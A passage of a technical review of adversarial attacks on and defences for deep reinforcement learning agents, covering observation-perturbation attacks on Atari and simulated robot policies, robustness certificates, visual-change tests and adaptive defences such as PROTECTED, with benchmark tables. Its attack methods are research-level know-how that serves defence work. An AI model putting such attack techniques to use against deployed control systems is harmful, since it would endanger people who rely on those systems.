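Suppose a car brakes, and braking has an estimate of 50 and a lower bound of 45. Moving left has an estimate of 49 and an upper bound of 52, so it adds $1\times(52-45+0.5)=7.5$ to the loss. Accelerating has an estimate of 10 and an upper bound of 47, so it adds $40\times(47-45+20)=880$. Training therefore mostly discourages accelerating when the car should brake, and does little about the near-tie between braking and moving left. Robot forces have no finite list of actions to compare, so RADIAL instead trains on pessimistic probabilities, using the lowest the bounds allow for actions that turned out well and the highest for actions that turned out badly.

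### What an action certificate proves

Convex relaxation can also provide an action certificate, a proof that no observation in $B(s)$ can give another action a higher Q-value than $a^*$. The proof holds if the upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ is at most zero for every alternative $a$.

Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with convex relaxation on four games and set $\varepsilon=1/255$, which is one brightness step in an image with 256 levels. Ten-step PGD reduced undefended agents to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and to 0 in Freeway. An agent adversarially trained on Pong by an earlier method also scored −21. The SA-DQN agents did far better:

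| Game | Return, no attack | Return, 50-step PGD | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The Pong and Freeway results are proven for the episodes tested, so no future attack at the same $\varepsilon$ can change them. At the first step, the certificate guarantees that the agent takes the same action as it would without an attack, so the game moves to the same next state. The action in that state is also certified, and so on to the end, which makes the attacked episode identical to the clean one. In Freeway, the guaranteed score is 30, compared with 34 for an undefended agent that isn't attacked.

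With even one uncertified step, the return is no longer guaranteed, because the attacker may be able to change that action and move the game into states that nobody has checked. To prove a minimum return, a tester would have to follow every action the attacker might cause. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, there are up to $m^n$ sequences (Zhang and colleagues print $n^m$, which appears to be a slip). Two actions at 50 steps give more than $10^{15}$. So the 98.4 per cent certification rate in BankHeist does not prove a minimum return, and the only evidence for RoadRunner is that PGD failed. A second Pong agent, trained with PGD in place of convex relaxation, also kept its 21 points under attack, though none of its actions were certified.

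Certificates also cover only the starting positions in the test, not every position the game might start from, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence". They don't show that the original action was good, and they don't cover changes outside $B(s)$, such as a slightly rotated picture. For robots, any change in the observation shifts the forces a little, so a certificate can only limit the size of the shift. A lower bound on the return would also require bounds on the physics.

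Oikarinen and colleagues suggest an estimate that needs less computation, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the tester lists the actions that the bounds leave possible and takes the one the policy rates lowest. This takes one episode instead of $m^n$. The estimate can be too low, because the bounds may allow actions that no real observation would cause, or too high, because the action the policy rates lowest may not lead to the lowest return.

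### Attacks on one step at a time

PGD on an Atari agent pushes it away from its preferred action, regardless of the consequences. Critic-based attacks push the agent towards low-value actions, as estimated by a critic network $Q(s,a)$. The attacker lowers $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ by changing only the observed state $\hat s$. The first argument remains the true state $s$ because the robot is still in that state. An earlier version used the altered state for both arguments when computing the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

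PPO learns only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, and not $Q(s,a)$, so attackers looked for an observation $\hat s$ with low $V(\hat s)$. Such an observation shows the robot a bad situation but doesn't necessarily make it act badly in the real one. An undefended Walker2d agent kept 4,589 of its 4,620 points under this attack. A second attack, maximal action difference (MAD), looks for the observation that changes the action most, whether or not the change is harmful, and left the agent with 4,469 points.

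Under Robust Sarsa, the same agent fell to 914. In this attack, the tester runs the finished policy and trains a new critic on what happens, so the attack doesn't depend on the critic left over from training. The new critic is penalised for reacting sharply to tiny changes in the action, because sharp reactions give misleading gradients. An undefended pole-balancing agent kept a perfect 1,000 when the attacker's critic was trained without this penalty, but fell to 92 when the penalty was added. On an undefended humanoid robot, however, the attack did more damage without the penalty, leaving 716 points rather than 1,036, so a tester has to try both versions.

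Some defended agents held up well against these attacks. A pole-balancing agent with the SA penalty and convex relaxation kept all 1,000 points under either critic. A humanoid trained with SA-PPO earned 6,624 points without an attack and 6,074 under the worst of five attacks, while the undefended humanoid fell from 5,271 to 884. Ordinary adversarial training did worse. A Hopper agent trained with critic attacks on half its steps earned only 174 points even without an attack.

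### Attackers that plan over the episode

In the motorway example, a car earns a point per second for a minute and loses 50 for a collision. Suppose that at second 20 an attacker can make the car either brake, which loses 3 points of progress, or move into a lane that ends ten seconds later. The lane change loses no points by itself, because a car with accurate observations will merge back in time.

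An attacker who maximises the damage at each step makes the car brake. Five such attacks lower the score from 60 to 45. An attacker who plans ahead makes the car change lanes, then at second 30 alters the reading that shows where the lane ends. The car crashes, and the score is 30 − 50 = −20.

Robust Sarsa would have chosen braking even with a perfect critic, because it learns its values from unattacked episodes. Its value for the lane change therefore assumes no later attacks, whereas the next state's value in the equation for $\tilde V$ includes all of them.

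SA-RL, which Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and two co-authors introduced in 2021, learns to plan in this way. Like the learned attacker of Xiao and colleagues, it receives the negative of the victim's reward. It takes in the true state and outputs a false one. The same paper used the attacker in a training method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which trains the attacker against a frozen victim, then the victim against a frozen attacker, and repeats.

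SA-RL has to choose a value for every number in the observation, which is hard when the observation is an image. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the attacker into a director and an actor, a method they call PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). The director learns by reinforcement learning which action would hurt the victim most in the long run. The actor uses gradient search to look for a change within $\varepsilon$ that pushes the victim towards that action. In an Atari game, the director chooses from at most 18 actions instead of all possible images. If the victim has a stochastic policy, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as it can.

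Splitting the attack this way does not weaken it if both parts work perfectly. A false observation affects the episode only through the victim's action probabilities, and Sun and colleagues prove that at least one worst set of probabilities lies at the outer edge of what the attacker can reach. In practice both parts are approximate, so PA-AD gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

On undefended Pong agents with $\varepsilon=0.0002$, PA-AD drove the score down to −21, while SA-RL left it at 20 out of 21 after the same amount of training. That $\varepsilon$ is about a twentieth of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software converts them to decimals. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the victim's weights.

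Sun and colleagues then ran the attacks on the same defended robots. Their ATLA agents also have a memory network and the SA penalty. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training attacker.

| Environment | Defence | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | None | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
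| | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | None | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,129 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |

On Walker2d, SA-PPO scored about 1,800 points more than an undefended agent under the SA-RL attack, but only about 240 more under PA-AD. One likely reason is that the SA penalty applies to states the agent visited in training, and an attacker that plans ahead can steer the agent into other states. ATLA had trained against a planning attacker, but on Ant it still lost nearly all its reward to a stronger one.

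PA-ATLA held up best, but it had trained against PA-AD, the attack that beat the other defences. On Hopper it earned 2,521 under PA-AD. It did worst under SA-RL, which it hadn't trained against, earning 1,529 compared with ATLA's 1,772. Its worst result was still better than ATLA's, which was 1,232.

Sun and colleagues rank the defences by average return across the five attacks. On Walker2d, this puts SA-PPO (3,259) ahead of ATLA (3,178), although SA-PPO's worst-case return is lower. The average also rises whenever testers add another weak attack.

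### Training on an estimated worst case

Running a learned attacker during training is expensive. WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), published by Yongyuan Liang and colleagues in 2022, estimates the damage without running one. It uses convex relaxation to find $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$, the set of actions that an attacker could cause in state $s$. An extra network then learns a worst-case value $\underline Q$ from the target

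$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})}\underline Q(s_{t+1},\hat a)$$

The target estimates an action's value if the attacker causes the worst available action at every later step. In the motorway example, the lane change would now get a low value, because the estimate includes the crash that a second attack could cause. Training favours actions with high worst-case values and penalises changed actions more heavily in states where the wrong action would do the most harm.

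The result depends on the quality of the estimate and on the code. If the bounds are loose, $A_{\text{adv}}$ contains actions that no attacker could cause, and the agent becomes too cautious. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that the original WocaR code computed its bounds with $\varepsilon=0.01$ in every environment, whereas tests on these robots usually allow 0.05 to 0.15. The code also left out the weighting by state.

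### Whether robustness has to cost performance

Training against the strongest attacker tends to produce robots that are hard to disturb but not very good at their task. In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues measured this on four robots in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. On Ant, ordinary PPO had a return of 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst of six attacks. An agent trained on the max–min problem had returns of 1,709 and 1,648. The paper measures robustness as the share of its return that an agent loses under attack, which is only about 4% for the second agent. A policy that ignores its observations would also score well on this measure, so it needs to be read alongside the return.

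Li and colleagues argue that the conflict is avoidable in most practical tasks, even though the three-state world suggests that it sometimes isn't. They consider only false observations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that restriction, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best against the strongest attacker. The three-state world doesn't meet this restriction, because the attacker can show state 2 in place of state 1 and the best action differs between them.

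The disagreement is over whether two situations within $\varepsilon$ of each other can require different actions. They can when a car is near the distance at which it has to start braking, although a wrong choice so close to that threshold may do little harm.

If the two goals agree, something else must cause the loss, and Li and colleagues attribute it to the training process. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. Under the strongest attack, every fragile policy scores very low, including those between a poor robust policy and a good one, so training gets stuck at the poor one. In a small worked example, this happened to about a third of starting policies.

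Their remedy, BARPO, combines some ordinary training with training against a milder attacker, which tries to change the agent's action as much as possible instead of minimizing its return. On Ant, BARPO's return was 5,024 without an attack and 2,825 in the worst case. The next best worst-case returns were 2,364 for RADIAL and 2,355 for SA-PPO, though SA-PPO did slightly better than BARPO without an attack, at 5,367. On Walker2d, BARPO's worst-case return was 2,699 and the next best was 1,064. These are medians over 17 training runs, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

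### Thousands of attackers for each agent

Andam and colleagues published another defence in September 2026, along with the largest test of the older ones among the studies here. The defence, Advis, estimates the return under attack from episodes that the agent has already played without one. It reweights each episode according to how much likelier its actions would have been under attack:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

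Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played the episode and $\pi^{wc}$ is RADIAL's pessimistic probability. If a bad action had a probability of 0.1 and an attacker could raise it to 0.3, that step triples the episode's weight. Advis needs no attacker, extra episodes or extra network.

Multiplying many ratios makes the weights unstable. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, limit extreme weights and raise $\varepsilon$ slowly during training. Reweighting still gives no information about states that the agent never visits without an attack, and a planning attacker may lead the agent to those states.

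Andam and colleagues wrote advrl, a software library with new versions of the main defences and attacks, for the tests. Learned attackers have settings, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned attacker makes any defence look good. They tried 432 settings of PA-AD on six defences, and the strongest 5 per cent against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5 per cent against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers for each agent (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa), while earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. Testing the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment.

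Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | Hopper, $\varepsilon=0.075$ | Walker2d, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
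| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the best worst-case reward in all three environments, and RADIAL lost almost no reward on HalfCheetah. But robustness still comes with lower ordinary performance. Without an attack, Advis had the lowest reward of the six on Hopper and about 1,800 less than WocaR on Walker2d. Its robustness also depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Under Robust Sarsa on Walker2d, its reward fell from 3,190 at $\varepsilon=0.05$ to 910 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

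PA-AD, the newest attack, was the strongest in only one of the 18 combinations of defence and environment. Robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in ten and SA-RL in seven, although some of the gaps are tiny. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA scored 3,737 points against PA-AD and 4,701 against SA-RL, but only 1,624 against Robust Sarsa, an attack from 2020 that doesn't account for its own later interference. Testing with only the more recent attacks would have overstated PA-ATLA's worst-case return by more than 2,000 points.

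The two recent studies rank the older defences in opposite orders on HalfCheetah with $\varepsilon=0.15$. Li and colleagues measured worst cases of 2,270 for WocaR, 1,443 for the SA penalty and 1,327 for RADIAL, while Andam and colleagues measured 4,028 for RADIAL, 3,796 for the SA penalty and −89 for WocaR. Extra attackers can't explain the difference, because they can only lower an agent's worst case, and two of the three figures are higher in Andam and colleagues' study.

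The agents themselves must have differed. Li and colleagues used the defences' official code, while Andam and colleagues rewrote it for a newer version of the simulator. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA code added far too little random noise to its search early in training, a bug that most later projects inherited. RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper. Andam and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas earlier studies had often added the SA penalty to other methods. No experiment separates these causes, and neither study includes the other's new defence, so there is no direct comparison of Advis and BARPO.

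Andam and colleagues also used the full set of attackers to choose the final settings for each defence, then reported the results from those same attackers. Some of the chosen agents may have scored well partly because the attackers happened to train badly against them. Training new attackers after the choice would correct for this, but it would take several thousand more processor-hours.

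## Hardened Atari agents under ordinary visual changes

The attacks in those tests grew steadily stronger, but each kept every observed value within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, dropped that limit and made more ordinary changes to the picture, such as brightening it or rotating it by a degree or two. Performance collapsed for nearly all the defended Atari agents and for the undefended ones too. When Korkmaz made the changes milder, the undefended agents performed better than the defended ones over a wide range of settings.

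### Six changes and their size

In each test, Korkmaz altered every frame of a game in the same way, using one of six changes:

- Brightness and contrast. Each pixel value $s$ becomes $\alpha s+\beta$.
- Blur. Each pixel takes the median value of the 3×3 or 5×5 block around it.
- Rotation. The picture turns about its centre by between 1.4 and 5 degrees.
- Shift. The picture moves by one or two pixels.
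- Perspective. The picture tilts as if the camera had moved, and no corner moves more than three pixels.
- Compression. The picture loses fine detail and gains the blocky artefacts of a heavily compressed image.

An attacker can make any of these visual changes without access to the victim's weights or outputs. On a real robot, nudging the camera would be enough to produce some of them.

These changes may look slight to a person, but they are far larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose one row of the screen reads 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0, a white object on a black background. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0. Two values have changed by 255 brightness levels, whereas the Atari tests of SA-DQN allowed a change of one level.

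Korkmaz therefore measured the size of each visual change with LPIPS, a score that passes the original and altered images through an image-recognition network and compares its internal activations. Korkmaz compared these scores with those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that alters the agent's action. Across five games (BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot), 27 of the 30 combinations of game and visual change had a lower LPIPS distance than that attack.

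A low LPIPS distance doesn't guarantee that a change is imperceptible, although Korkmaz describes these changes that way. The Riverraid contrast setting was $\alpha=2.4$ and $\beta=-275$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this turns everything darker than about 115 black, which a player would probably notice.

The measure of harm is the share of the available score that the agent loses:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{altered score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

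The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so an agent whose score falls from 21 to 0 under a visual change has a drop of 50 per cent.

The performance of standard agents, trained with a variant of DQN called double DQN, fell by at least 96 per cent under every visual change in BankHeist and Pong. It fell by 80 to 97 per cent in Riverraid, 64 to 91 per cent in JamesBond and 58 to 66 per cent in TimePilot. Rotating the BankHeist picture by 1.4 degrees left the agent with 2 points, compared with 15 under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

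### Hardened and standard agents compared

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same settings, to agents hardened with SA-DDQN (the double-DQN version of SA-DQN) and RADIAL. The table gives the percentage drop in score.

| Game | Change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Brightness and contrast | 88.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| | Compression | 96.0 | 100 | 98.4 |
| | Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 |
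| | Blur | 0.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| | Rotation, 1.4° | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| | Shift | 100 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Pong | Brightness and contrast | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| | Compression | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| | Perspective | 99.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| | Blur | 80.5 | 90.1 | 100 |
| | Rotation, 3° | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| | Shift | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hardening gave almost no protection against most of the changes, but these figures don't show that it made the agents worse. The standard agents' largest advantage in the table is 3.8 points, and the BankHeist agent hardened with SA-DDQN was almost unaffected by a blur that ruined the standard one. The settings were strong enough to break the standard agents, and when every agent scores near the minimum, differences between them are hard to measure.

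The evidence that standard agents are sturdier comes from a separate experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. With $\beta$ between 3.1 and 20, brightness made the hardened agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the standard agent. At $\beta = 40$, the value used in the table, both kinds of agent fail. Hardened agents therefore seem to fail at lower brightness than standard agents do. Korkmaz concludes more broadly that adversarial training "fails to provide robustness", but this doesn't fit the blur results, which favour hardened agents.

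### Why hardening might hurt outside the ball

The 2023 paper explains the failures in terms of spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In Riverraid frames, the Carlini–Wagner attack added fine detail, while the brightness and perspective changes weakened the low frequencies. Korkmaz argues that an agent trained only against fine-grained changes becomes more vulnerable to changes in the rest of the spectrum.

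Measuring the images doesn't show which frequencies the agents depend on. An earlier paper by Korkmaz, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), comes closer by comparing the perturbations that fool hardened and standard agents. Those computed against hardened agents lie at lower frequencies, as the theory predicts. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Blur and compression both affect fine detail, yet the SA-DDQN agent that resisted blur in BankHeist lost 96 per cent of its score to compression. RADIAL, also trained against small pixel changes, lost nearly all of its score to both.

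*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) instead examines the values an agent learns. Under these defences, an agent counts as robust if its top-ranked action stays the same everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the true state. Training can achieve this by moving the actions' estimated values further apart, even if the new estimates are wrong.

One of the paper's proofs shows how. It uses $\varepsilon=0.05$ and two states one unit apart. In state 1, action A is worth 0.005 and action B is worth 0. In state 2, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 1. Under a linear value function that is accurate in both states, the higher-valued action changes from A to B about 0.024 of the way from state 1 to state 2. That point is inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around state 1, so the accurate function isn't robust. If the function instead assigns 0.8 to A and 0.7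 to B in state 1, A has the higher value throughout the ball. The function then counts as robust and still gives the right action, but it overestimates A by a factor of 160. The original fault was mild, since choosing B in state 1 lowers the value by only 0.005.

Korkmaz tested whether real agents have distorted values by forcing them to take their second-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of states, then repeating the test with their lowest-ranked action. Each figure below is the drop in score averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%.

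| Game | Hardened, second-ranked | Hardened, lowest-ranked | Standard, second-ranked | Standard, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

Taking the lowest-ranked action should do more harm than taking the second-ranked one. It did for the standard agents, but it did less harm for the hardened agents, so their ranking of the actions they don't normally choose is unreliable. The hardened agents also assigned higher values to their best action than the standard agents did, although both earned similar scores.

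The paper's *Supplementary Material* reports similar problems with RADIAL and attributes the safety failures found earlier to the distorted values. Hardening measurably distorts the agents' action rankings, but no experiment tests whether this distortion causes the visual failures. A poor second choice could matter if a brighter picture pushes the best action out of first place, but the 2026 tests changed only the actions, not the pictures. Researchers could test the link by training agents at several values of $\varepsilon$ and checking whether the ranking errors and the failures under brightness changes grow together.

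### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind PA-AD) credit Korkmaz with noticing that attacks bounded by $\varepsilon$ miss an important class of changes. They tested rotation and shift on DP-DQN, a newer defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true picture from what the agent has seen. On Freeway, where an undefended and unattacked agent scores 34.1, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD with $\varepsilon=15/255$, 27.2 when the picture was rotated by one degree, and 26.8 when it was shifted by one pixel.

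These simple changes did slightly more damage than the bounded attacks, even when those attacks used fifteen times the $\varepsilon$ in the SA-DQN tests, but they did not come close to making the agent collapse. Sun and colleagues also dispute that such changes are stealthy. An autoencoder trained on clean frames had about twice the reconstruction error on rotated frames as on frames altered by PGD at $\varepsilon=1/255$, and nearly three times the error on shifted frames, a difference that a detector could use.

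Their own attack, SHIFT, also goes outside the ball, generating realistic frames that show a different situation, such as a pedestrian crossing with the pedestrian removed. When SHIFT replaced every Freeway frame while staying close to the real course of the game, a standard DQN scored 1.2 and three hardened agents scored between 10.2 and 20.2. In the driving simulator AirSim, the hardened agents did worse than the standard one, scoring between 0.9 and 5.4 compared with 9.8.

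SHIFT also poses a different problem from brightening the picture. A person could still play Pong on a brighter screen, but a driver who relies only on the camera can't brake for a pedestrian missing from the image.

The comparison in which standard agents do better than hardened ones under mild visual changes still comes from Korkmaz's own work. A 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, repeats the same figure and does not report a second experiment. Sun and colleagues' main results don't include a direct comparison of standard and hardened agents under rotation or brightness changes.

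Research on robots gives some indirect support. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial training introduced new kinds of error into robot controllers. *REDACT* (2026) studied walking robots that see through a depth camera. Training on images partly hidden by vines did little for robots facing two other kinds of corruption, and their success rate with stray depth readings fell to 1.9 per cent. Training on stray readings did help with random noise, and vice versa, probably because both disturb depth values across the whole image. The study used ordinary training on corrupted images, with no attacker, so it supports the general worry about narrow training but does not test Korkmaz's explanation.

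### Did the defences break a promise?

A defender of SA-DQN or RADIAL can object that a rotated picture lies outside the permitted set $B(s)$, so it breaks no guarantee. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers arguing that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance, but that argument also covers only changes within $B(s)$.

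The objection is right about the certificates. Zhang and colleagues' proof for their Pong agent covers only changes of up to one brightness level, so a tilted picture doesn't invalidate it. In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz also reports that perturbations computed from a standard agent made a hardened Pong agent lose its entire score. If that agent had the same certificate, the perturbations must have been larger than one brightness level. "Neither robust nor safe" is too sweeping, because the agents were robust to the changes their designers had specified.

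Korkmaz's side can reply that attackers choose their own methods, and someone who can tilt a camera has no reason to limit the change to one brightness level per pixel. According to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, the original SA-DQN work also aimed at robustness to natural measurement errors. A slightly crooked camera is one such error, but it falls outside the permitted set that the guarantee covers. Korkmaz is right that passing a test inside that set is weak evidence of how an agent will cope in use.

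But failure outside the threat model doesn't by itself count against the defence. If a tilted camera makes the hardened and standard agents fail equally badly, hardening does no harm in that situation and still protects against small pixel changes. It is more serious when hardening makes an agent fail where a standard one would have coped, as in the brightness experiment and AirSim. A certificate for $B(s)$ doesn't measure that harm, however tight its bounds are.

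## Attacks that start and stop during deployment

An agent trained with SA-PPO or WocaR uses the same policy whether or not it is under attack, so its caution lowers its reward whenever there is no attack, which is most of the time if attacks are rare. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, proposed an agent that has several policies and learns during deployment which of them to use. It did well when attacks switched on and off, but they did so on a preset schedule or at random, and no attacker tried to exploit the way the agent adapts.

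### The cost of constant caution

Max–min training optimises only the return under the strongest attack, so it will greatly reduce the return in episodes without an attack if that slightly improves the worst case. On HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues measured a return of 5,048 for ordinary training and 1,412 for max–min training when there was no attack. Random noise changed these returns little, to 4,463 and 1,363. Under the strongest of six attacks, ordinary training scored −213 and max–min training scored 1,079. Given these figures, the strongest attack would have to run in about 74 per cent of episodes, with no attack in the rest, before the max–min policy earned more on average.

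Liu and colleagues expect weaker attacks because an attacker may have to get past protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere, and because finding the best attack is itself a hard learning problem. They therefore want an agent that does nearly as well as possible both against whichever attack it meets and when there is no attack.

### Building a small set of policies

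Their method, PROTECTED, first trains a set of policies that suit different attacks. The others dominate a policy if some random mixture of them does at least as well against every attack, in which case the set doesn't need it. Here is an invented example with a single attack:

| Policy | Return, no attack | Return, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Cautious | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Timid | 4,000 | 2,500 |
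| Middling | 5,400 | 1,900 |

Timid can be discarded because it earns less than Cautious in both columns. Neither Fast nor Cautious beats Middling in both, but an agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between Fast and Cautious averages 5,500 without an attack and 2,000 with one, so Middling can be discarded too.

Real attackers have far too many options for anyone to fill in such a table. PROTECTED instead adds one policy at a time, training it alongside an attacker by repeating three steps:

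1. Find the policy already in the set that does best against the current attacker.
2. Adjust the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that one.
3. Train the new policy to earn more against the adjusted attacker.

This attacker looks for conditions in which the existing set does badly compared with what a new policy could achieve, rather than conditions that give the lowest return. These may involve a strong attack, a weak one or none. If the set holds only Fast, Cautious's 2,000-point lead under attack is the largest available, so Cautious joins next.

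Liu and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance $\delta$, an idealised version of this process always ends with a set of policies that includes, for each attack, one whose return is within $\delta$ of the best possible. But the set may have to be huge. They construct a task with two states, two actions and $H$ steps in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short of the best possible return against some attack. With 20 steps, avoiding this shortfall takes over a million policies, although the proven shortfall is only 0.25 out of a possible return of 20.

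Five policies were enough for the main results on the robots. The first Ant policy took 5 million training steps and each later one took 2.5 million, for a total of 15 million.

### Choosing a policy from observed returns

The networks don't change during deployment. The agent keeps a weight $\omega(\pi)$ for each policy and draws one at random before each episode, in proportion to the weights. It then updates them with EXP3, a standard rule for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible:

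$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R_s(\pi)\Big),\qquad \hat R_s(\pi)=\begin{cases}R_s/\omega_s(\pi) & \text{if the agent used }\pi\text{ in episode }s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the return in episode $s$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond. Dividing by the weight corrects for the agent using some policies rarely. If the agent picks a policy one time in ten, each return it earns with that policy is multiplied by ten.

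EXP3 keeps regret low. Regret is the difference between what the best single policy in the set would have earned, against the attacks that actually happened, and what the agent earned:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

where $\nu_t$ is the attack in episode $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent used.

Suppose an agent that can use Fast or Cautious plays ten episodes and is attacked in episodes 4 to 7. Fast alone would have earned 6 × 6,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 40,000, and Cautious alone 6 × 5,000 + 4 × 3,000 = 42,000. If the agent used Fast for the first five episodes and Cautious for the last five, it earned 41,000. Its regret is the 1,000 by which it fell short of Cautious alone, or 100 per episode. Switching at the right moments would have earned 48,000, but regret is not measured against that total.

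For $K$ policies and $T$ episodes, EXP3 guarantees an expected regret per episode of at most $2H\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, where $H$ is the highest possible return. With five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is about a fifth of $H$. Lowering it to a twentieth of $H$ takes nearly 13,000 episodes.

This guarantee requires a small set of policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently keep regret low relative to every possible policy. In their hard case, the attacker shows the agent the same meaningless observation at every step, so the agent must search $2^H$ possible action sequences for a good one by trial and error. They note that the result may not apply when the attacker can make only small changes to observations.

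### Returns under fixed attacks

The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR, generally the strongest of the older defences in the study. The last two columns show the learned attackers, which plan over the whole episode.

| Robot | Defence | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | WocaR | 3,616 | 3,633 | 3,277 | 2,390 | 2,579 |
| | PROTECTED | 3,652 | 3,653 | 3,332 | 2,526 | 2,896 |
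| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,156 | 4,244 | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
| | PROTECTED | 6,319 | 6,309 | 5,916 | 6,085 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 6,032 | 5,969 | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |
| | PROTECTED | 7,095 | 6,297 | 5,457 | 5,089 | 4,411 |
| Ant | WocaR | 5,596 | 5,558 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| | PROTECTED | 5,769 | 5,630 | 4,683 | 4,524 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED leads in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Its figures are averages over 50 episodes and appear to describe the agent after it has adapted. Finding the best policy for a new fixed attacker took up to 800 episodes. The learned attacks are the strongest of 108 attackers per defence. Andam and colleagues later trained far more, 2,328 per agent, so some of these returns are probably too high.

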